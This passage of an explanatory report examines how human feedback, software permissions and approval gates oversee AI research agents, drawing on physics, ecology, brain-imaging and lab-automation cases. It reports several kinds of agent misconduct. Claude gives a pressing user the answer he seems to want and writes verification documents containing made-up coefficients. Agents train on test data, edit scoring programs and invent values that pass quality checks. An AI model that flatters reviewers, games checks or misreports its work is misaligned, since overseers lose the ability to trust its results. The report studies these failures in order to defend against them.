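A more serious error was in the factorisation formula at the start of the calculation, which splits the prediction into parts that can be calculated separately. Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and all the later results depended on it. The formula looked natural, so Schwartz also missed the error at first, and he needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem. Schwartz then told Claude, in one short instruction, which part was wrong and to derive a new one from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated what followed.

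When asked in general terms to check again, Claude found some errors, but it tended to stop after the first one, and it reported none while the central formula was still wrong. When Schwartz asked it to verify its formulas, it repeatedly wrote documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper.

Specific tests worked much better. For example, a prediction of this kind must not depend on an arbitrary reference scale used in the calculation, and it must agree with a direct calculation when expanded to limited precision. Claude had not identified the right tests on its own, but once Schwartz explained how to do them, it completed each in about five minutes. Every test exposed faults in the equations or the code.

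Checks by other models also helped. GPT and Claude caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. Schwartz took agreement between Claude, GPT and Gemini as a good sign, but he still found a few places where all three missed terms.

Anthropic lists 110 drafts, 270 sessions and 50 to 60 hours of human oversight, or about half an hour per draft. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI. A supervisor who could not recognise a wrong factorisation formula might have saved even more time but published a paper containing the error.

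### When comments on the output miss the cause

Schwartz could trace the error because he could read the derivation. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) studied what happens when a reviewer sees only the output. A coding agent had to write a program that builds a 3D scene of a house with a few trees and cars around it.

One person looked at pictures of the scene and judged whether every object was present, stood on the ground, had a plausible size and did not collide with the others. Three groups of ten runs used increasingly detailed instructions. All 30 runs failed on collisions, so none met all four criteria.

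The most detailed instructions told the program to check for collisions with all objects in the scene. Three consecutive runs then went as follows:

1. The program counted the ground as an object. Every possible position touched the ground, so the program ran out of time before placing anything, and the picture had no trees or cars.
2. The evaluator commented that objects were missing. The agent rewrote the placement code but left the house out of the collision checks. The trees and cars appeared, but now there were overlaps.
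3. The evaluator commented on the overlaps. The agent put every object back into the checks, including the ground, and the program ran out of time again.

Both comments were accurate, but several faults in the code can make a tree disappear, and the picture doesn't show which one caused it. The agent made a separate repair for each comment, so fixing one symptom brought back the other.

Wang and Wang then added one rule to the task description, telling the agent to leave the ground out of the collision checks. The agent succeeded within three rounds in each of three new tests. This shows that the agent could do the task once it had the missing fact. It was not a test of a reviewer who can see the code, because the rule came from people who already knew the cause.

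The comparison is also slightly uneven because the earlier groups stopped after two rounds. A third round might have helped them, although the alternating failures make that doubtful. The study used one evaluator, one kind of task and one family of models.

Reading all the code would take up the time that commenting on pictures was meant to save. Wang and Wang suggest showing reviewers something in between, such as a summary of the run that reports timeouts and repeated collisions. For the lake project, a count of bloom dates by month would be enough for the ecologist to see the August dates without reading any code. The final figure of four days per degree doesn't show them.

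### Comparisons with and without feedback

The few controlled comparisons of research agents come mostly from machine learning. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks (sets of test tasks) for other research agents. They wanted tasks that current models cannot solve, so a benchmark is better when models score lower on it, as long as its tasks are sound. The model that built the benchmarks also judged whether they were sound.

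The agent revised each benchmark over ten rounds. The table gives the scores of Nemotron, a model whose results the agent never saw:

| Subject of the benchmark | Human feedback | Nemotron's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 80 |
| Replies to peer reviewers | One sentence before the run | 81 |
| Replies to peer reviewers | Detailed instructions and selected sources before the run | 39.1 |
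| Dead-end research ideas | One sentence before the run | 75.4 |
| Dead-end research ideas | Detailed instructions and selected sources before the run | 52 |
| Faulty training code | Detailed feedback before the run only | 83.8 |
| Faulty training code | The same, plus three instructions halfway | 48.8 |

A one-sentence statement of intent made little difference. Detailed feedback before the run lowered the score by 28 to 41 points compared with no feedback. However, the agent with no feedback also chose its own subject, and the detailed feedback combined instructions with selected sources, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown.

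The test on faulty training code isolates the effect of guidance more clearly. The benchmark had stopped getting harder by the fifth round, so Li and colleagues continued it in two versions that differed only in whether the agent received further guidance. The guidance made the benchmark harder, lowering the score by 35 points. It kept the same subject but gave specific instructions, telling the agent to set tasks lasting several hours, build them from complete files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaves.

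Each condition appears to be a single run with ten tasks, so these differences are rough estimates. They were also smaller for a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. On the benchmark about dead-end ideas, it scored 90.7 after the one-sentence feedback and 84.4 after the detailed feedback.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared seven schedules of feedback on ten machine-learning topics. Their system takes an idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. They scripted the expert guidance instead of using live reviewers, and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10:

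| When guidance came | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Before the experiments | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| After the experiments | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Both before and after | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| At three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| At the boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| At every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Early guidance alone raised the mean score by 0.25 points and late guidance alone by 1.05, but the two together raised it by 3.24. Liu and colleagues explain that the two kinds of guidance fix different problems. On one topic, early guidance cut an unmanageable design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late guidance kept claims within what the results supported, but it could not fix a paper whose experiments had produced no results.

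Intervening at every stage did worse than intervening at a few chosen stages. Most of the extra interventions were plain approvals, which gave the agent no new information.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. If the best schedule and no guidance were equally good, a difference at least as large as seven accepted papers against two would arise about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test, treating the runs as independent). In the one topic that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the score comes from the system's own final quality check, a stage at which the best schedule also included guidance, so the scores may favour that schedule.

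On that topic, the agent was comparing ways to estimate how well a model will work on new data. Without guidance, all eight methods showed exactly zero bias, so the paper could not compare them. In a separate run with guidance, the scripted expert asked the agent to check that the methods gave different results. The resulting paper reported real differences between nine procedures and scored 8, compared with 4 for the paper written without guidance.

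A separate test on 25 topics shows where guidance helped within the experimental work. Two AI reviewers scored each part from 0 to 1:

| Part of the work | Without guidance | With guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 0.938 | 0.968 | 0.030 |
| Running the experiments | 0.562 | 0.578 | 0.016 |
| Analysing the results | 0.442 | 0.523 | 0.081 |

The gain was largest in analysis, where the agent had been weakest. The code was already close to the maximum score, which left little room for improvement.

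Feedback does not always help. *PaperClaw* (2026) reports that a paper written with continuous human feedback and one written without it both scored 7.0. Another attempt without feedback stalled before producing results and scored 3.0. *PaperClaw* concludes that feedback mainly improves the weakest runs. This is plausible, but the two papers that tied were on different topics, so comparing their scores reveals little about the effect of feedback.

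### How feedback is kept

Feedback in the agent's context affects the current session but may be lost afterward unless someone or something writes it down. During Schwartz's project, Claude crashed in the middle of a task and lost its context, but the task files preserved its earlier work.

The simplest way to store feedback is in a file of instructions that the agent reads at the start of each session. In his file, Schwartz told Claude never to skip steps with phrases such as "this becomes", and to either show the calculation or admit that it did not know. He found that such files helped a little, but not enough.

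*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes stronger resistance in 2025 models. The coding agent kept using an outdated command despite written instructions and current documentation. After an error, it often blamed the software libraries and went back to the versions in its training data. More recently, however, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely cheated on research tasks when the instructions explicitly prohibited it.

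Stored feedback can also outlive its usefulness. The ecologist's rule that blooms must fall before June would be wrong for mountain lakes that thaw late. AutoResearchClaw therefore reduces the weight of each lesson over time. A lesson with severity *s* that is *t* days old has the weight

*w* = *s* · 2^(−*t*/30)

A lesson with a severity of 0.8 starts with a weight of 0.8, which halves every 30 days and so falls to 0.2 after 60 days. When Liu and colleagues let lessons last forever, contradictory advice built up after about 15 runs. With a half-life of seven days, useful lessons expired too soon.

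Removing the store of lessons lowered the mean score from 5.62 to 5.14. But that test used fully automatic runs, so it measured the value of storing lessons from the agent's own failures, not the value of storing human comments.

The system also learns from approvals. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher tends to overrule it and proceeds alone where the researcher nearly always agrees. This saves time if the researcher checks the work before approving it. But if approval fatigue leads the researcher to approve work without checking it, the system will also learn to pause less often.

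Some feedback concerns which questions are worth pursuing. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) stores one researcher's taste in a program that the agent consults whenever it chooses a direction. The reasoning is that an agent guided only by a score tends to make small refinements to its current best result, and the score does not indicate which direction to pursue next.

Feedback can also be used to train the model. This can affect every later project, but it is harder to inspect or undo than a line in a file. Logs of accepted and rejected outputs are the easiest training data to collect, but they are noisy. In customer support, *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) found that 37.2% of rejected suggestions were acceptable. Staff had rejected some of them out of personal preference or to make a small edit. Recording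 a standard reason for each rejection would help separate these cases from real errors.

### Agents that please the reviewer

Training an agent on human approval rewards whatever reviewers approve, even when it is wrong. Wang and Wang cite earlier theoretical work showing that feedback can become systematically misleading when people see only part of what an agent does. An agent that alters a curve to make a plot smooth may then earn more approval than one that reports a rough but unaltered result.

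Agents can also give in to a reviewer's pressure during a single project. Schwartz found that if he pressed Claude for long enough, it would give him the answer he seemed to want, even without justification. Repeated questioning can therefore produce false corrections as well as real ones. It is safer to ask for a calculation without hinting at the outcome.

A similar tendency appears in software, even when the comments come from another AI. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave two models automated review comments on code that broke none of the project's rules, and each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. Some of these edits may have been useful, since at least one comment identified a real design problem. But when the code broke the rules, the comments didn't clearly improve the models' repairs. The fact that an agent acts on a comment is therefore poor evidence that the comment was right.

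Tests that do not depend on anyone's opinion can help keep human feedback from rewarding misleading results. Suppose reviewers approve 60% of honest results, because the rest look disappointing, and 95% of results that the agent has adjusted to look right. Training on approvals would then favour adjusting. If a test also rejects a share *d* of the adjusted results and none of the honest ones, the approval rate for adjusted results falls to 0.95 × (1 − *d*). Training would then favour honest results once *d* exceeds 1 − 0.60/0.95, or about 37%, so the test can change what the agent learns even if it misses most adjusted results.

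Ding and colleagues point to systems such as Eureka, which keeps a reward program written by a language model only if it measurably improves training. When Liu and colleagues removed the check that matches reported numbers to recorded results, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten. Three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced, so the quality score was rewarding invented data.

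A test helps only with the faults it can detect. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) calls this coverage and gives the example of a program that checks the form of code but not how the code behaves when it runs. The paper with eight identical zeros passed AutoResearchClaw's check on numbers because the zeros were real measurements.

Agents can also learn to pass the test without satisfying the reviewer. Li and colleagues collected 169 records of research agents' work that contained cheating, such as training on the test data or editing the scoring program to keep only the best run. They inserted the cheating in 128 of the records. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat.

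Eight models then tried to find the commands used to cheat. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheats found with the share of accusations that were correct. External tests reduce an agent's incentive to please a reviewer, but agents can cheat on the tests too, so the test results also need checking.

One protection is to withhold some test results from the agent. Li and colleagues did this with Nemotron's scores, so the agent could not tailor its benchmarks to that model. The ecologist could similarly date the blooms in ten lakes by hand and use those dates only to assess the agent. If the ecologist tells the agent which lakes it got wrong, that information becomes feedback, and the next independent test will need different lakes.

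## Setting limits on what an agent may do

A boundary is a limit, chosen in advance, on what an agent may use or do. An ecologist sets one when she withholds data on ten hand-dated lakes from the agent. A boundary can prevent mistakes that feedback would correct only after the agent had made them. But it works only against mistakes that somebody foresaw, so laboratories also use approval gates, points where the agent must stop until a person agrees.

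### How boundaries work

A laboratory can enforce a boundary in three ways. It can instruct the agent, have software refuse the action, or make the action physically impossible:

| What the boundary limits | Instruction | Permission that software withholds | Hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and files | "Don't open the test data" | The agent's account can't read that folder | The data are on a disconnected computer |
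| Tools and network | "Use only these two databases" | A filter blocks every other address | The machine has no network connection |
| Money and computing time | "Spend at most $200" | The scheduler stops jobs at the limit | The agent has one small machine |
| Methods of analysis | "Use the model in the plan" | The system runs only the analyses on a list | None |
| Physical actions | "Stay below 900 °C" | The control program rejects higher settings | A cut-out switches the furnace off |
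| Published claims | "Don't call this a cause" | Only a person can submit the paper | None |

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing the permissions into a specification separate from the agent. Software between the agent and its tools checks each request against the specification, so the limits do not depend on the agent restraining itself. According to Chen and colleagues, Brain Researcher, the system for brain-imaging analysis, applies this idea by isolating analysis tools in containers that restrict which files and network connections they can reach. A tool that needs wider access runs in a relaxed mode with extra logging.

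Permissions stop some kinds of misconduct but not others. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes systems that looked at test data during training and chose easy benchmarks over representative ones. Withholding the test data prevents agents from looking at it. File permissions can't make an agent choose a representative benchmark, so a person has to name the benchmarks in advance.

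A spending limit prevents a large bill, but it doesn't make the agent plan sensibly. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an agent that failed to see that one of its settings was far too demanding for a six-hour limit on processor time. Such an agent may hit the limit halfway through its work, so a budget also needs a rule that the agent must stop and report when the money or time runs out.

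Limits on claims mostly concern wording and responsibility. Brain Researcher's rules forbid an agent to present an association in one dataset as a causal mechanism, or a prediction tested only within one dataset as a clinical biomarker. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. The scientists who use them must oversee the work, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about it.

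### Why instructions are the weakest limit

An instruction is text that a language model processes along with the rest of its context. The instruction changes what the model is likely to do, but the model can still overlook it or interpret it too narrowly.

Available measurements from research tasks, including those on cheating in *Aligning Autoresearch*, suggest that agents mostly follow the rules they are given. Chen and colleagues had seven models choose tools for 60 brain-imaging tasks under a fixed protocol. The models broke the protocol in four of 420 attempts, about 1%.

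Even a low rate of rule-breaking adds up over a long project. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each task and the tasks are independent, it has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 100 tasks. Software that withholds a permission refuses every request for it, unless the software is misconfigured. No study seems to have tested the same limit on research tasks both as a rule and as a software restriction, so the size of the software's advantage is unknown.

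Some limits that software appears to enforce are only instructions to the agent. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks for physical models to explain measurements of tiny light emitters in diamond and silicon carbide. A structured prompt tells the agent to confirm, before each new phase of the analysis, that the required files exist, the calculations have converged, and the log contains no errors. The agent applies these checks to its own work. A separate program could check the files and the log without relying on the agent.

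Brain Researcher has a similar weakness. In every case study that involved an AI agent, the agent ran the analysis and called Brain Researcher for checks and record-keeping, so the record covered only the steps for which the agent made a call.

### What scientists want to keep under human control

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by Ai2, a research institute that develops AI models and scientific tools, reports interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2 grouped the scientists' concerns into five dimensions of trust: validation (being able to check the work), privacy (protecting sensitive information), objectivity (recognising bias), accountability (knowing who answers for the findings) and transparency (seeing how the agent reached the findings).

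Software permissions directly enforce only one of these five, privacy. The other four depend on people reading records of what the agent did. Even a correct result may be unusable if the agent opened confidential files that the researcher had not authorised it to open.

Many of the scientists would delegate time-consuming work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and handling repetitive administration. But they wanted people to keep making the scientific judgements and to stay responsible for the findings. Ai2 concludes that scientists should also help decide which tasks agents take on and how to evaluate them.

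EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that the scientists disagreed about what AI should be allowed to do. One biologist would not let AI come up with research ideas, but an anthropologist was open to having it write up standard methods and findings. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness when reviewers use AI on other people's unpublished work. A political scientist feared that restricting what AI may discuss would obstruct research on political violence, while others wanted stronger protection for data about people.

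They also saw risks to learning. Automating a procedure might save time for an experienced scientist who already knows it, but a trainee might learn from doing it by hand. A laboratory could therefore reasonably set different limits for two people using the same agent.

All 17 scientists worked in the United States and came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. Ai2 calls the study exploratory, and the participants were partly describing what they expected from more autonomous systems, not what they had seen. The interviews show which concerns exist but not how common they are. *From Overload to Insights* (2026) found similar preferences among scientists who used an agent to analyse complex data. They were willing to rely on it when it cited its sources, explained what it was doing, and let them intervene.

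### A research loop with a budget and a stopping rule

Chen and colleagues give an example of a contract that limits a whole research loop in Brain Researcher. The question is whether features of brain scans predict a behavioural score. The contract sets these limits:

- The agent has a budget of three cycles.
- It may use only prediction models, with the variables it adjusts for chosen in advance. It may also repeat the analysis with different maps of brain regions.
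- It has to work through a series of planned tests, from confirming that the data exist to ruling out leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training.
- It must ask a person if it meets a serious fault it can't resolve, or if it wants to do something outside the allowed methods.

In a hypothetical project under this contract, a check before the first cycle finds that the list dividing participants into training and test groups is missing. The system blocks the analysis, and the agent may only find the list, choose a different kind of analysis, or end the project. It finds the list, and in the first cycle the scans predict the score better than chance. The second cycle repeats the prediction with other maps of brain regions, and the third compares the result with predictions from shuffled data.

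After each cycle, a program called the critic assesses whether the work resolved an open problem or only repeated what the agent already knew. It can continue, stop or call a person. Each level of testing permits a stronger claim:

| Level | What the agent has to show | Strongest permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The data and tools are available | The analysis can run |
| 1 | A first signal appears | There is an exploratory signal |
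| 2 | The signal survives changes of method | The result holds under stated conditions |
| 3 | Leakage and chance do not explain it | The result is valid within this dataset |

The loop stops when the agent has passed the planned tests or used up its budget. It also stops if progress stalls, a serious fault remains, the software can't recover from a failure, or the critic calls in a person. However good the results are, the agent can't claim that the prediction works in a different group of people, because the contract ends at level 3.

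This contract is an illustration. In a real search, Brain Researcher had 116 slots for testing ways to predict cognitive ability from scans in the Human Connectome Project, a large public dataset. It used 20 in one round and 96 in the next. Twelve of the 96 failed for technical reasons. A later run filled in the missing results, but the original record still lists the 12 failures and marks that round as invalid. Keeping that record matters because an agent that could quietly replace failed runs could also replace disappointing ones.

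### Fixing the plan before the agent sees the outcome

Searching through many methods makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose all 116 methods were useless and their results were independent. With the 326 participants in the search, each method's correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√326, or 0.055. The highest of the 116 correlations would on average be about 2.56 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.14. If the researcher then tested that method, unchanged, on new participants, its expected correlation would be zero.

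Fixing the plan means writing down the question, the data, the measure, the allowed alternatives and what would count as failure before the agent sees the outcome. This prevents the agent from switching to a measure that gives a more pleasing answer after it sees the result. The agent may explore other data first, but it can't count that exploration as a test.

The search for ways to predict cognitive ability produced a best correlation of 0.487. The researcher then held a closely related method fixed and evaluated it ten times. Its median correlation was 0.332, compared with 0.235 for a reconstruction of a published method. The evaluations used fewer participants and a different procedure, so selecting the best result from the search may not explain the whole drop. They also drew on the same group of people as the search, so even 0.332 may be too high.

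Another Brain Researcher project shows more clearly how a fixed plan can change a conclusion. The agent was studying TRIBE, an AI model that predicts brain activity from video, sound and language. It compared how the model represents 15 pairs of sound categories in its early and late layers. The pair with the largest change, tools and voices, was inconsistent across collections of recordings, so the agent proposed speech and tools instead. The researcher approved the choice and fixed the prediction that these two categories move closer together in the later layers.

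Three sets of new recordings supported the prediction in 11 of 12 comparisons. The agent then tested four collections it had not used before, again with a fixed rule. Three of the four matched the prediction, but the p-value was 0.13, or 0.40 after correction for several tests, so the result was inconclusive. Without a fixed plan, an agent could have stopped after the first three sets, or found a reason to exclude the one new collection that did not match.

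Brain Researcher can seal a plan with a hash, a short code computed from the text, to show that nobody has changed it. Even a small edit produces a different code. A hash doesn't show when somebody wrote the plan, so a careful laboratory would also have an outside service record the time. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the full procedure, with a plan sealed before the run, only on an example that didn't use a language model.

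Locking a plan can also preserve a mistake in it. The agent in the lake project could commit to the yearly peak as its definition of the bloom, follow the plan perfectly, and still answer the wrong question. A person who knows the lakes should therefore read the plan before the agent locks it.

Some problems appear only in the results. When Kleidermacher and colleagues' agent analysed light from a diamond device, models with three or four emitters scored better than the model with two. But the better-scoring models implied that the light faded faster than the instrument could measure, so the agent disqualified them. The reason was sound, but an agent that can disqualify models after seeing the results could also discard one because its answer was inconvenient. A plan could rule out values the instrument can't measure before the analysis starts. If nobody foresees the problem, the agent can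 record the change to the plan and treat the new result as exploratory until it passes a test on other data.

### Where to put approval gates

Whether a step needs a person's approval depends on three questions. Can the agent undo it? What does an error cost? Would a later check catch it? A simple formula combines the answers. A gate is worth having if

*g* · *p* · [(1 − *d*) · *L* + *d* · *F*] > *k*

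Here *p* is the chance of an error at that step, and *g* is the share of errors the reviewer would catch. *d* is the chance that a later check would catch the error instead. *L* is the loss if nobody catches the error, *F* is the loss if a later check does, and *k* is the cost of the approval. *F* is high for steps the agent can't undo, because catching the error later doesn't repair the damage.

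In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system plans experiments and robots carry them out. Suppose a robot is going to heat a mixture of common powders, and the chance of an error is 2%. A reviewer would catch half of the errors before heating, and each approval costs $20. Without a reviewer, a later X-ray measurement would catch 90% of the errors, but each would already have wasted $200 in materials and furnace time. An error that the measurement missed would cost $1,000. Requiring approval would therefore save only $2.80 per experiment on average (0.5 × 0.02 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 200)), which is less than the $20 it costs.

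Now suppose the laboratory is about to announce a new compound. An uncaught error costs $50,000 in wasted follow-up work, an error caught later costs $5,000, and later checks catch only 10% of errors. With the same error rate and the same reviewer, the gate saves $455. The same reasoning suggests these gates:

| Step | Can the agent undo it? | Cost of an error | Would a later check catch it? | Gate |
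|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a recipe | Yes | Almost nothing | Yes, before anything moves | No |
| Heat common powders within set limits | No | A sample and some hours | Usually | No |
| Use a toxic ingredient for the first time | No | Injury or contamination | Too late | Yes |
| Use up a rare sample | No | The sample, permanently | Too late | Yes |
| Announce a new compound | Only by retraction | Other laboratories' time | Perhaps years later | Yes |

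*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko et al., 2023) describes Coscientist, an early system unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist. Coscientist used the wrong name for a command to a heating and shaking device, then looked up the documentation and corrected its program. Human review would have added little, because the device can't run a command that doesn't exist. But it would run a valid command that set a dangerous temperature, which is why a furnace needs a temperature cut-out.

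A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic compounds, made its most damaging error in interpreting X-ray data, a step it could have repeated at almost no cost before publication. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that A-Lab made 41 of its 58 target compounds in 17 days. Slow reactions caused most of the 17 failures, which cost little more than materials and furnace time. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the successes and concluded that none of the compounds was new. It estimated that two-thirds were probably known materials whose atoms were arranged in a less orderly way than A-Lab's X-ray analysis assumed.

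Early decisions in an analysis also deserve a human approval step, even though the agent can easily undo them at the time. Gueroudji, Mallick and colleagues (2025) warn in *ControlA* that an agent's errors can spread unnoticed through a workflow and corrupt later results. When Kleidermacher and colleagues repeated their agent's work from the same starting document, most of the variation came from the research plan, and the computations that followed were more consistent. A scientist who has time to approve only one step should probably choose the plan.

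Evidence about gates in physical laboratories is scarce, partly because few organisations rely on AI there. R&D World reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 life-science leaders in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and 1% saw it delivering value in laboratory experiments.

### Loosening limits with a track record

A laboratory can start with tight limits and relax them as the agent proves reliable. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Even as oversight loosens, the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin.

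If a reviewer checks *n* cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, these limits double to 6% and 1.2%. A laboratory would need about 3,000 cases with no errors found to show an error rate below one in 1,000, even if its reviewers caught every error.

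Sampling also takes time to reveal a decline. If an agent starts getting 2% of its results wrong and a person checks 20 each week, the person has a one-in-three chance of finding an error in any week, so the first would turn up after about three weeks on average. The laboratory should decide in advance how many errors will make it return to full approval, because otherwise it may explain away each one.

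A track record is harder to build in research than in prescribing, because prescribing an acne treatment is a narrow, repeated decision, while an agent's next project may share little with its last. A laboratory can still keep a separate record for each kind of step. If an agent has correctly converted 500 data files, the laboratory might let it convert files on its own, but not decide which lakes to exclude. The laboratory should start new records when the underlying model is updated.

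### The case against tight limits

The main objection to limits is that they remove the speed that makes agents useful. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report that scientists save nearly seven hours a week with AI and put most of that time back into research. Approvals could easily use up those hours. In Brain Researcher's study of cocaine use, the agent made 1,347 tool calls over about six days. Approving every call, at one minute each, would have taken about 22 hours, roughly three times the average weekly saving. Approving only the 45 jobs the agent sent to a computing cluster would have taken 45 minutes.

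Most of those approvals would also have been routine, which leads to approval fatigue. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of requests, and more often when a task required more expertise. Requiring approval for every output would therefore interrupt them for many results they now accept without comment. The lack of follow-up suggests they would approve most of these results without a closer look, though it does not show that the results were right.

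Tight limits can also prevent discoveries. In the search for ways to predict cognitive ability, the best of the first 20 methods reached a correlation of 0.373, and 27 of the next 96 beat it. Some of those 27 probably did so by chance, but a limit of 20 methods would have ended the search before the agent tried the one the researcher eventually chose.

These objections apply more to approval gates than to permissions, because a gate takes a person's time whenever the agent reaches it, while a permission takes time mainly when somebody sets it up. A laboratory can therefore give an agent freedom within firm limits, for instance by letting it run any analysis on a copy of the data with a fixed budget, and require approval only for the plan, the irreversible steps and the published claims.

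Firm limits can fail if they make the approved system too inconvenient. R&D World reports on a November 2025 survey of 150 bench scientists by Sapio Sciences, which sells laboratory software. Many were frustrated with their electronic notebooks, and 45% were using public AI tools through personal accounts to make up for the notebooks' shortcomings. A laboratory's permissions, budgets and logs do not cover those accounts.
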